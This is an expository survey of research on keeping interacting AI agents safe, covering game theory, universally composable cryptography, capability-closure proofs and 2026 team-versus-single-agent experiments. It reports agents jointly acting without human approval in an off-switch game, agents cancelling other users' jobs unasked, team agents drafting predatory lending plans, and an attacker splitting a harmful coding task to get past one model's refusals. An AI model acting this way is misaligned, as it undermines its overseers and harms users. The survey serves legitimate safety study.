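# Institutional and cryptographic mechanisms for the safety of interacting AI agents

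## Why aligned agents may not be safe together, and what a trusted setup is

Institutional and cryptographic mechanisms for multi-agent safety are arrangements placed around AI agents rather than changes to the agents themselves. Examples are contracts between agents, registries that record who owns which agent, programs that block forbidden actions, and cryptographic protocols that let strangers check each other's claims. These mechanisms are meant to keep a group of agents from doing harm when the good behaviour of each agent is not enough. The subject borrows from game theory, economics, law and computer security, and much of its vocabulary is older than the AI systems it now describes.

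Here, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through its own actions and with some independence. It books the trip or runs the code, where a plain chatbot would describe how to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines a principal as the person, group or other entity on whose behalf an agent acts, and alignment as acting according to the principal's values and preferences. Some writers reserve "alignment" for systems whose conduct is also good or beneficial. We use "individual alignment" in the narrower sense, to mean the tendency of an agent, considered on its own, to act as its principal or developer intends. Developers train some regard for other people into their models, so commercial agents seldom serve only their users, but the definition doesn't require that regard.

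Composition means running several agents so that they interact. They may exchange messages or only change a shared environment, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) counts both as interaction. For example, two agents that never communicate still affect each other if they trade in the same market or use the same server.

Some safety properties hold for a system whenever they hold for every agent in it. If no agent ever opens a connection to the outside, and the agents are the only route out, then the system never opens one either. Other properties do not carry over in this way. For example, ten agents that each spend at most $100 can together spend $1,000. It is harder to tell whether alignment carries over.

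The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes the inference that individually aligned agents will be safe together as the prevailing assumption in AI safety research. It rejects that inference on the grounds that safety depends on how agents are connected and in what order they speak. Few researchers defend the assumption explicitly, but it fits the common practice of testing models one at a time. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude from experiments that alignment "does not compose by default". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a similar case, but points out that no study it reviews established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. A defender of the inference could therefore blame every bad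 result on a flaw in a single agent. A small example from game theory avoids this objection, because we can stipulate that the agents in it are faithful.

### Two faithful agents and a bad result

For example, two firms might share a server, each with an agent that fetches data for it. Each agent can either limit its requests or take as much capacity as possible. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the benefit to firm A and the second is the benefit to firm B.

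| | Agent B holds back | Agent B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A holds back** | 3 / 3 | 0 / 5 |
| **Agent A grabs** | 5 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

Grabbing brings firm A 5 instead of 3 if agent B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if agent B grabs. Grabbing is better for firm A whatever agent B does, so an agent that serves firm A faithfully will grab. Firm B faces the same payoffs, so its agent grabs too, and each firm ends with 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both agents held back.

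This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting (here, grabbing), yet all do worse if all defect than if none do. Making either agent more loyal would not help, because if firm A swapped its agent for one that holds back, firm A would fall from 1 to 0.

Making each agent care about the other firm as well as its own can remove the dilemma, but only if the agents care enough. Suppose each agent values the other firm's benefit at a fraction w of its own firm's. If the other agent holds back, holding back is worth 3 + 3w and grabbing is worth 5, so holding back is better only if w exceeds 2/3. If the other agent grabs, holding back is worth 5w and grabbing is worth 1 + w, so holding back is better once w exceeds 1/4. Above 2/3, both agents hold back and the dilemma is gone. Between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent's best move is the opposite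 of the other's, which is a new coordination problem. An agent that cares this much is also easy to exploit, since against an agent that cares only about its own firm, its firm gets 0 and the other firm gets 5. Few firms would probably pay for such an agent unless they could be sure that the other side had one too.

One stronger reply is that real agents often meet again and can punish a partner that grabs. That can sustain cooperation, but it can also start a race. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution over many rounds. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested prevented collapse only 54% of the time. Those models are now old, so the figure is better treated as proof that the problem can occur than as an estimate for current systems.

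The other reply applies only to software, because two agents may be copies of the same model. Each could reason that the other will choose as it does, so that the only possible results are 3/3 and 1/1 and holding back is the better choice. Decision theorists dispute whether this reasoning is sound. Even if it is, each agent needs good grounds for believing that the other is similar, and it has none when the other comes from a rival developer. The remaining approach is to change the agents' situation rather than the agents themselves, for instance with contracts that alter the payoffs.

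### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The shared server is an example of one way a group of agents can go wrong. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways, based on whether the agents have the same goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In one experiment, a driving model trained on American rules moved right to make way for emergency vehicles, while another trained on Indian rules moved left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained versions of the same model. Each trained model followed its own rules, but the two sets of rules were incompatible.

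Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap. The term is broader than in everyday speech and covers any outcome that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else, so the 1/1 result counts even though nobody fought. A low-stakes example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies a more serious case, in which agents draw on a shared energy reserve. Each withdrawal meets one agent's current demand, but many withdrawals can leave too little for the group later.

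Collusion is cooperation that someone has good reason to oppose. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up together. This benefited the stations' owners at drivers' expense.

These distinctions matter for the choice of remedy. Miscoordination should become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because in those cases the agents' own goals conflict with the desired outcome. A remedy for conflict can also be a tool for collusion. A binding agreement that takes two firms from 1/1 to 3/3 would work equally well for two petrol stations that want to collude.

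An outsider can cause harm by deliberately combining agents, even if the agents' goals don't conflict. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones and others in which an attacker split a harmful programming task between a capable language model that refused harmful requests and a weaker one that had lost its safeguards. The attacker didn't have to break the capable model's safeguards, because the difficult pieces it was given looked innocent. The attacker then used its output with the weaker model, which did the rest. Either model alone produced the vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, while the pair produced it 43% of the time.

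### The same problem in cryptography

Cryptographers saw this pattern decades ago in protocols that are secure alone but fail when they run beside others. A cryptographic protocol is a procedure in which several parties exchange messages, and it should preserve some property, such as secrecy, even if some of them cheat. *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2006) collects examples of these failures. In each, the attacker uses information from one run to break another.

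A sealed-bid auction shows how a scheme that protects a single bid can fail when there are two. Each bidder first publishes a commitment, which hides the bid and prevents the bidder from changing it later. In a well-known scheme, the commitment to a bid x is the number c = g^x · h^r, where g and h are public and r is random. To open it, the bidder reveals x and r. Suppose a rival multiplies c by g and submits the product as its own commitment. The product equals g^(x+1) · h^r, which is a valid commitment to x + 1. Once the honest bidder reveals x and r, the rival reveals x + 1 and r, and wins by one unit. The scheme kept the honest bid hidden until it was opened and prevented both bidders from changing their bids, but it did not ensure that the bids were independent, a property that applies only when there is more than one bid.

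Another of Canetti's examples adds an odd step to a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The prover sends the verifier a puzzle that only the prover can solve. If the verifier returns the right solution, the prover reveals its secret. Otherwise, the prover solves one puzzle of the verifier's choosing. The secret is safe in a single run because the verifier cannot solve the prover's puzzle. With two runs at once, a cheating verifier can submit the puzzle from run two as its own choice in run one, return the prover's solution in run two, and receive the secret.

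An attacker can design new protocols specifically to interfere with an existing one, so patching each of these holes as it appears would not rule out new ones. Cryptographers therefore looked for a definition of security under which a protocol stays secure no matter what other protocols run alongside it.

They compare the real protocol with an ideal process in which all parties privately hand their inputs to a perfectly trustworthy party, who computes the results and hands them back. In the auction, this party would be an honest auctioneer who tells nobody anything until bidding closes. The real protocol has no such party, but it counts as secure if an attacker can do no damage in it that an attacker could not also do in the ideal process.

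Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, made the comparison much stricter. Earlier definitions in effect let an outside observer set the inputs at the start and see the outputs at the end. Canetti added an "environment", which represents everything else going on in the world and can exchange information with the attacker at every step. For every attacker on the real protocol, there must be a simulated attacker on the ideal process such that no environment can distinguish the two cases, except with negligible probability. An observer who looks only at the start and the end would miss what happens in the puzzle example, where information moves back and forth between the two runs while both are still going on.

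Protocols that meet Canetti's strict standard are called universally composable, and a composition theorem applies to them. If a large system is secure when it relies on an ideal trusted party for some task, it remains secure when a universally composable protocol for that task replaces the trusted party. This holds for any number of copies of the protocol, running alongside any other protocols. The theorem requires that outside programs neither access nor share the protocol's inner workings. Canetti also shows that the standard is no stricter than necessary, because any definition strong enough to guarantee basic security inside every such larger system already implies it.

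### Why a setup is necessary

*Universally Composable Commitments* (Canetti and Fischlin, 2001) proved that two parties connected only by a communication channel cannot meet this standard even for the sealed envelope. The simulated attacker has to tell the ideal trusted party which value a cheating committer has put in the envelope. It sees only the committer's messages, so it must be able to extract the value from them. But a dishonest receiver could then run the same extraction program on an honest committer's messages and learn the value before the envelope is opened, so the commitment would hide nothing.

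Canetti and Fischlin solve this problem by giving all parties a common reference string in advance, drawn at random from a known distribution. In the proof, the simulated attacker chooses the string and can plant a hidden key in it that lets it read commitments. In real use nobody holds such a key, so receivers cannot read the commitments. Their paper also notes that commitments are possible without a string if the two parties have helpers, most of whom stay honest.

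Cryptographers call this kind of help a trusted setup because the parties must trust whoever provides it. *Treading the Impossible* (Canetti, 2007) surveys the options. Whoever generates the reference string can undetectably destroy the protocol's security by keeping the hidden key or drawing the string from a different distribution. With a registry of public keys, each party must fully trust only the registrar that handles its own key, and needs the other registrars only to issue well-formed keys. Another option replaces the string with known limits on message delay and clock drift.

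Sharing one setup among many protocols brings back some of the earlier problems. In the simpler of Canetti and Fischlin's two schemes, an attacker can tamper with commitments, much as in the auction, once two runs use the same string. More generally, if every protocol in a system can use the same setup, and the setup only gives out public information, universally composable commitments are again impossible. Even knowing who sent a message requires some setup, such as a public list linking names to keys.

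### From protocols to AI agents

Writers on AI agents use the term more loosely, to mean anything that all parties rely on before they interact, such as a shared key, a registry, a piece of hardware, or an institution that enforces contracts. The lesson applies reasonably well to agents, since those that start as strangers usually need something outside themselves before they can rely on each other. But the theorems do not carry over, so calling an agent protocol composably secure is only an analogy unless someone has proved it secure in Canetti's framework, as researchers have done for at least one such protocol.

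There are two reasons to be strict about this. First, an honest party in the framework is a program that follows its protocol exactly, and a language model that takes instructions from whatever text it reads is not obviously such a program. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues observe that agents conversing in free-form natural language fall outside the threats cryptographers have modelled. Second, the framework compares a protocol with a specification but does not assess whether the specification is good. Even if the two firms' agents sent their moves to a perfectly honest referee, both would still grab, and each firm would still get 1.

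Cryptographic tools can still supply parts of a trusted setup. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows which key was used to sign the message, but linking that key to a person or company requires a registry. Remote attestation is hardware-signed evidence of which software a distant machine is running. Anyone who accepts it relies on the chip's maker and on the chip's resistance to tampering, and it does not show whether the software behaves well. A zero-knowledge proof could let an agent show that it has permission for a purchase without disclosing its user's budget, but it would not show that the purchase is wise.

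For any mechanism, one should ask what it guarantees, against whom, and what must be trusted for the guarantee to hold. The answers are unusually clear for the commitment with a reference string. It guarantees that a value stays hidden until it is opened and cannot change in the meantime, against any attacker with realistic computing power, whatever else that attacker is running. One has to trust that the string was drawn as described, that nobody kept a hidden key, and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. The answers will be less clear for a contract between two companies' agents. The contract may protect each company against the other but not protect their customers, and it requires trusting, among other things, whoever judges that a breach has occurred and collects the penalty.

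## Proofs that safety can be lost when agents are combined

In the shared-server example, both agents could have held back but chose not to. A group can also be dangerous because of what its members can do together, regardless of what they would choose. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents can sometimes reach a forbidden result together even though neither can alone.

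### Capabilities, rules and closure

In Spera's model, a capability is anything a system can do, such as searching a database or booking a flight. Each rule has a set of capabilities as preconditions and another set as effects, and it fires only when all its preconditions are present. Spera calls the capabilities and rules together a capability hypergraph. An arrow in a hypergraph can start from several points at once, so unlike an arrow in an ordinary graph, it can show that two capabilities are both needed for a third.

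The closure of a set of capabilities is everything that can be reached from it. To compute it, one applies every rule whose preconditions are in the set, adds the effects, and repeats until nothing new appears. In one of Spera's examples, a travel system starts with the ability to interpret a request and to look up a customer's profile. Interpreting the request makes flight search, hotel search and a visa check available. The profile and the two searches together allow price comparison, which leads to the bookings. After five rounds the closure contains all twelve capabilities in the example.

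The designer also lists some capabilities as forbidden. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains none of them.

### The proof

Suppose there are three capabilities, u1, u2 and f. Only f is forbidden, and the only rule is that u1 and u2 together produce f. Agent A has only u1, so the rule doesn't apply and the closure of {u1} is {u1}. Agent A is therefore safe, and so is agent B, which has only u2. Together they have both u1 and u2, so the rule applies, the closure of {u1, u2} is {u1, u2, f}, and the pair is unsafe.

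For example, u1 could be the ability to read a hospital's private records, u2 the ability to send messages outside the hospital, and f the ability to leak the records. An agent that summarises records and an agent that emails suppliers each pass inspection, because the first cannot send anything out and the second has nothing private to send.

The proof depends on the rule having more than one precondition. If every rule had just one, we could trace any reachable capability back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability. One of the two agents would have that starting capability, so it could reach the result alone.

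Spera concludes that "any architecture relying solely on component-level safety guarantees is structurally incomplete". This is slightly too strong. The hospital could pick one safe set of capabilities and admit only agents whose capabilities all lie inside it. Any group of admitted agents would also stay inside that set, so the group would be safe even though the hospital checked one agent at a time. This rule is very restrictive, because the hospital must ban either all reading of records or all outside messages. The theorem does show that the more permissive check, which admits any agent that could not cause the leak by itself, is not enough.

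### Testing a group

An unsafe set of capabilities is minimal if removing any one of them would make it safe. In the hospital example, reading records and sending messages form such a set. By Spera's test, a coalition (any group of agents) is unsafe exactly when its members' pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set. Adding capabilities never shrinks the closure, so a pool that contains an unsafe set is itself unsafe. Conversely, every unsafe pool contains a minimal unsafe set, which can be found by removing capabilities one at a time for as long as the rest stays unsafe.

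If we only need to know whether a particular coalition is safe, it is simpler to compute the closure of the pool. With n capabilities and m rules of at most k preconditions each, this takes time proportional to n + mk, so it is fast even with thousands of rules.

A designer could use a full list of minimal unsafe sets to decide which capabilities to keep apart, but the list can be so long that no algorithm can produce it quickly. Suppose a payment goes out once twenty approvals are in place, and each approval has its own two offices, either of which can give it. For each approval, a coalition could hold the approval itself or the login of either office. That makes 3^20 minimal unsafe sets, or about 3.5 billion, from only 61 capabilities and 41 rules.

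Spera seems to be wrong that deciding whether a given set is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that there is probably no fast method. For a set of ten capabilities, eleven closure computations are enough: one for the whole set, and one for each of the ten sets left after removing a single capability. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), repeats the coNP-completeness claim. The three-capability example contradicts another of the original paper's theorems, which states that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns. Starting from nothing, u1 and u2 each add one capability on their own, but together they add three. The original paper's central proof doesn't rely on either claim.

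### How common joint preconditions are

Spera also looked for joint preconditions in 900 recorded runs of tool use from two public benchmarks, 500 from ToolBench and 400 from TaskBench. A run counted if at least one step needed several capabilities together. This was true of 383 runs, or 42.6% (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people who labelled a sample by hand mostly agreed with each other, but Spera acknowledges that the rule might count too many or too few dependencies.

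We think this figure is very weak evidence of danger. It includes every joint precondition, and most are presumably harmless, such as a price comparison that needs both flights and hotels. The runs also involve single tasks done with several tools, rather than interactions between agents with different owners. It is also a little unclear where the data came from, since Spera's follow-up paper attributes the same 42.6% to a telecoms deployment with twelve capabilities.

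Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring danger in *When Safe Skills Collide*. They checked 1,520 skills (packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent) from the public registry ClawHub against ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, and 651 passed. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills, 22.25% matched a forbidden combination.

The scanner was designed to flag too much rather than too little. Based on a human review of 200 matches, an estimated 18.2% of matches were real risks, which suggests that about 4% of all pairs are risky. The hospital's combination, reading files and sending data out, appeared in 72% of the flagged pairs, but the reviewer upheld only 2 of the 20 sampled matches of that kind. Even at that rate of 4%, someone who installs ten randomly chosen skills, which form 45 pairs, would have about two risky pairs.

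Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would use a dangerous combination of skills when asked to. Given the same request and the same skills, some models complied every time and others nearly always refused. The combination determined what was possible, but whether a model complied depended on the model and the request. Compliance was no higher with a risky pair of skills installed than with an unrelated pair.

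### What the theorem leaves out

Spera grants that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have long studied rules of the form "if a and b, then c", and security researchers have spent decades studying attackers who combine permissions. The follow-up paper shows that the framework is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a database query language, and that any system with joint preconditions has the same weakness. Spera's contribution is to apply these ideas to AI agents. The warning seems sound, but the work doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

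The test can miss dangers if its list of rules is incomplete. If the hospital leaves out the rule that outsiders can read a shared calendar, an agent that reads records and edits the calendar will pass the test. The model can also overstate the danger, because it assumes that agents in a coalition pool everything. If the agent that reads records cannot pass text to the agent that sends messages, the real system is safer than the model predicts.

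In Spera's framework, adding a capability can never make an unsafe group safe, so the framework cannot directly represent a supervisor that stops a leak or a guard that checks each message before it goes out. A designer could model such protection only by first showing by other means that it works, then deleting the rule that it blocks.

Finally, the theorem covers only what agents can do. Two agents that could leak the records may never do so. To study what agents choose, we need a model that includes their goals and beliefs.

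### When agents that accept correction resist it together

An agent is corrigible if it lets humans oversee it, correct it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of agents may not be corrigible even though its members are. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes this point in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

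The starting point is an existing model of one agent and one human. The agent is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human, u, which may be negative. It can act at once, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Suppose the human knows u and never makes mistakes. Waiting then yields u when u is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is never worse than the alternatives. The agent defers because the human knows u and the agent doesn't.

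Real people make mistakes, so in the model the human approves the action with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait exactly when |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). For example, if σ and β are both 1, it waits when |μ| is at most 0.5. The agent defers as long as it is unsure enough about u, and stops once it expects the human's mistakes to do more harm than the human's knowledge does good.

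Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent under the same human. They call an agent individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when the other agent is off. A group is corrigible if "everyone waits" is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its choice alone, and if no equilibrium contains an agent that prefers another action to waiting. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop had already studied some simpler two-agent cases in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025).

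The paper's main example is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each controlled by its own agent, and a marketing manager who can stop either. Both agents want the firm to profit. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the profit is 0.4 times what campaign 1 would earn alone plus 0.6 times what campaign 2 would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. In each case σ = 1, and β = 1. The table gives the profit each agent expects, with agent 1's estimate first.

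| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10 / 0.10 | 0.41 / 0.03 | 0.48 / −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.49 / 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48 / 0.48 | 0.01 / 0.49 | 0 / 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), and the same holds with the roles reversed, so both agents are individually corrigible. But if agent 2 acts, agent 1 prefers acting (−0.10) to waiting (−0.18), because if it waited, the manager might run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 reasons the same way, and the only equilibrium in the table is for both to launch without asking.

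In general, when another agent also acts, an agent should consider its marginal contribution, which is the value of both actions minus the value of the other agent's action alone. It waits if its belief about that difference passes the single-agent test. If the values of the two actions are additive, the marginal contribution is the value of the agent's own action. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this additive case, individual corrigibility is necessary and sufficient for group corrigibility, for any number of agents. The other agents add the same amount to each of an agent's options, so the ranking of those options stays the same.

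They describe the additive case as "knife-edge" because small departures from it can break the guarantee. For instance, suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, and doing both actions brings a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent acts, the first agent's expected marginal contribution is 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5, so it no longer defers. But this agent was already close to the limit, and one that expected 0.2 would still defer. The fragility of the guarantee therefore doesn't imply that most groups of deferential agents would stop deferring.

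The result also depends on the human making mistakes. If the manager always picked the most profitable option, waiting would never be worse than acting, however uncertain the agents were, because the manager could choose anything the agents could have forced. The agents' fixed disagreement matters too. Each knows that the other holds the opposite opinion about the campaigns, but neither treats this as evidence. Agents that did, or that could talk before choosing, might behave differently, and Agrawal and colleagues leave both possibilities to future work. Their definition of incorrigibility also covers an agent that switches itself off without asking, which is usually less worrying than one that acts without asking.

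When agents serve different principals, safety can be lost without human error. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait for their governments, each nation gets 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. The payoffs are chosen for illustration and don't follow from the paper's theorems, but they suggest a remedy, which is to assure each system that the other will wait. A system with that assurance does best to wait too, since it gets 6 for its nation instead of 4. The same assurance would not be enough in the advertising example, where agent 1 prefers to act even if agent 2 waits.

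## Experiments comparing teams of agents with single agents

Formal counterexamples show that a group of safe agents can be unsafe, but they don't show how often this happens with real language models. The most direct way to find out is to compare a single agent with a team built from the same model and given the same work. Researchers published several such comparisons in 2026. Teams often did worse, though part of the difference comes from the agents' instructions rather than from their interaction.

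### Teams that serve one client

Shen and colleagues built "AI organizations", teams of agents that have different roles, exchange messages and work towards a common goal. They gave ten of their twelve tasks to a simulated consultancy. Each of these ten starts with a client's request for a proposal, modelled on a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%, and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poor or minority households that keep refinancing and paying late fees. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern email each other, and a communication director writes the proposal.

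A software team did the other two tasks, with a project manager splitting up the work and coding agents approving each other's changes. One task was to build a news recommender that gets more views if it recommends fake stories. The other was to write a policy for treating possible sepsis in intensive care, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

For comparison, a single agent using the same model also did each task. In the consultancy, this agent received a list of the team's roles and instructions to simulate a discussion among them before writing.

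Seven language models graded every proposal from 1 to 7 on two rubrics, and Shen and colleagues rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. The business rubric covers qualities such as originality, detail and value to the client. The ethics rubric comes from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, so a low score means the proposal departs from Anthropic's own standard. The software tasks needed no grader because Shen and colleagues ran the code and counted views and fake stories, or costs and missed sepsis cases.

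The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, for Claude Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5.

| | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consultancy** | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| **News recommender** | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| **Sepsis policy** | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

When given the bank's request, the single Opus 4.1 agent scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business, because it refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed financial education instead. The team scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business. Its plan targeted low-income postcodes, offered loans that led to automatic refinancing, and included paperwork to defend these practices to regulators.

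The scoring exaggerates the contrast somewhat. A refusal gets the top ethics score, but any proposal that replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one loses points under the business rubric, so each refusal pushes the two scores apart. Refusals explain only about a fifth of the ethics gap, however, which fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale when Shen and colleagues excluded them. Human raters also scored 74 proposals without knowing which system had written each one, and they preferred the single agent's, which averaged 0.72 against 0.38 for the teams'. Only one person rated each proposal, so it is unclear how much the raters would have agreed.

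The finding that teams are more effective seems less general. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent designs with a single GPT-4.1 agent across ten benchmarks, and at most one of the six had a higher average accuracy than the single agent. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that cooperating coding agents do much worse than one agent with the same total workload. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested newer models on a coding benchmark and found that teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and that scores differed significantly in only one of four comparisons.

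Shen and colleagues offer two explanations for the ethics gap. First, splitting up a task gives each agent only a narrow piece, and constraints that aren't written into that piece tend to get lost. Agents responsible for financial projections or web searches simply did them, whereas single agents saw the whole request and always discussed its ethics. Second, agents that did object had little influence. Other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, or added a cautious sentence to the plan rather than rejecting it. In the software team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve.

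These explanations come from reading transcripts, not from experiments that removed each factor in turn, and some failures may have had simpler causes. In one run of the news task, 88% of the team's top 50 articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for the single agent. One agent on the team had promised in the documentation to limit misinformation, while another had written code that moved likely misinformation to the top. That code would suit a list of articles for fact-checkers to review first, so the agent that wrote it may have misunderstood the task. The result was just as harmful, but fixing a misunderstanding requires a different remedy than fixing a willingness to spread fake news.

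The gap also depends heavily on the model. It was large for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-4.1 scored about equally low on ethics whether it worked alone or in teams. GPT-5 mini's teams often did worse than single agents even on the business goal, because agents failed to send emails in the right format. Team structure mattered much less. Across 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, flat and hierarchical structures gave similar results, and ethics depended mainly on the share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore it.

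### Separate agents for separate users

The consultancy's agents all worked for one client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different user and have to share something scarce. They ran 77 scenarios in four simulated environments, with up to five models. They compared two setups in each scenario. In the team setup, each user has an agent, and the agents can message each other. In the other setup, a single agent, the "coordinator", serves every user. They are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

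In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget. In one scenario, four researchers have jobs that need a total of 288 million tokens (the units of text a language model processes), but the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs her results for a launch review on Monday, while Rosa says hers can wait until Friday. Each agent initially hears only from its own researcher. All the jobs start automatically, so if nobody cuts anything, the budget runs out when they are about a third done, and almost none of them finish.

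In the second environment, four developers want their changes in a software release, but there isn't time to test them all before the deadline. The third is a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient means moving a routine one. In the fourth, a group orders food or books a trip together, and one member has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

The table lists the results for Claude Opus 5 first, then Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The clinic row gives the share of urgent cases in which the patient got an appointment in time and the patient they displaced got a new one.

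| | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| **Software release** | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| **Clinic** | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

With group orders and bookings, coordinators honoured the special request about twice as often as teams did. Communication helped a great deal with the computing budget, where teams that could not send messages achieved only 7% and 2% of the best possible value. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages.

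The computing budget resembles a social dilemma, since each user gains if the others give way, but the agents often failed to do even what their own users had suggested. As the number of agents rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the four-researcher scenario, Rosa had offered to wait, and Omar had told his agent to drop as many jobs as necessary. If their agents had taken up these offers, demand would have fallen from 288 million tokens to 126 million, which would have solved most of the problem without sacrificing any user's interests.

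GPT and Qwen agents instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The group score should not be the only measure of success, because a user whose job is cancelled has a reasonable complaint even if the budget went to something more valuable.

The clinic scenarios partly test whether scattered information explains the gap. In half of them, one caller gives all the facts that make a case urgent, and in the other half the facts arrive over two to five calls. With the facts together, teams came within about four points of the coordinator for three of the five models. Teams trailed by 8 to 36 points when the facts were scattered. For those three models, most of the gap therefore came from information that did not reach the right agent. Opus 5's teams,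 however, trailed by 12 points even with the facts together. In the scattered scenarios, for 57% of the patients they missed, the agent handling the case had all the necessary information but didn't make the booking.

### Which fixes helped

For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. They told the leader to put the budget where it would do the most good, and told the other agents to follow its decisions. Teams with a leader beat leaderless teams at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers also told the leader to rank jobs strictly by value relative to the resources used, teams of four and eight even beat the coordinator.

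That last comparison is not quite fair, because the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone", which could easily suggest an even split. A coordinator with the leader's instructions might have done just as well. The leaderless teams didn't have those instructions either, so the experiment does not separate the effect of having a leader from the effect of having clear priorities. Evidence from the software release suggests that clear priorities may matter more. Teams with a leader and a stated order of priority reached 97% of the best possible value, but Opus 5 teams that knew the order did about as well without a leader. Sonnet 5 teams did too, once their instructions also told them to drop the last change.

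In the clinic, more precise instructions alone raised success from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators' results without such instructions. The instructions told agents not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call.

Group orders failed partly because the agent placing the order often had not yet received the special request. Someone had sent it the request in at least 94% of runs, but the message had reached it by the time it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a guard, a program outside the model that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the guard, 73% of Opus 5 runs and 62% of Sonnet 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 46% and 30% of reruns without it. Letting only a leader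 check out made almost no difference. The guard did not prevent every failure, because agents sometimes ignored requests they had read. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against the request.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

Users' wishes can also be impossible to reconcile. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same model each had to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each of several Claude models, and each run lasted four hours.

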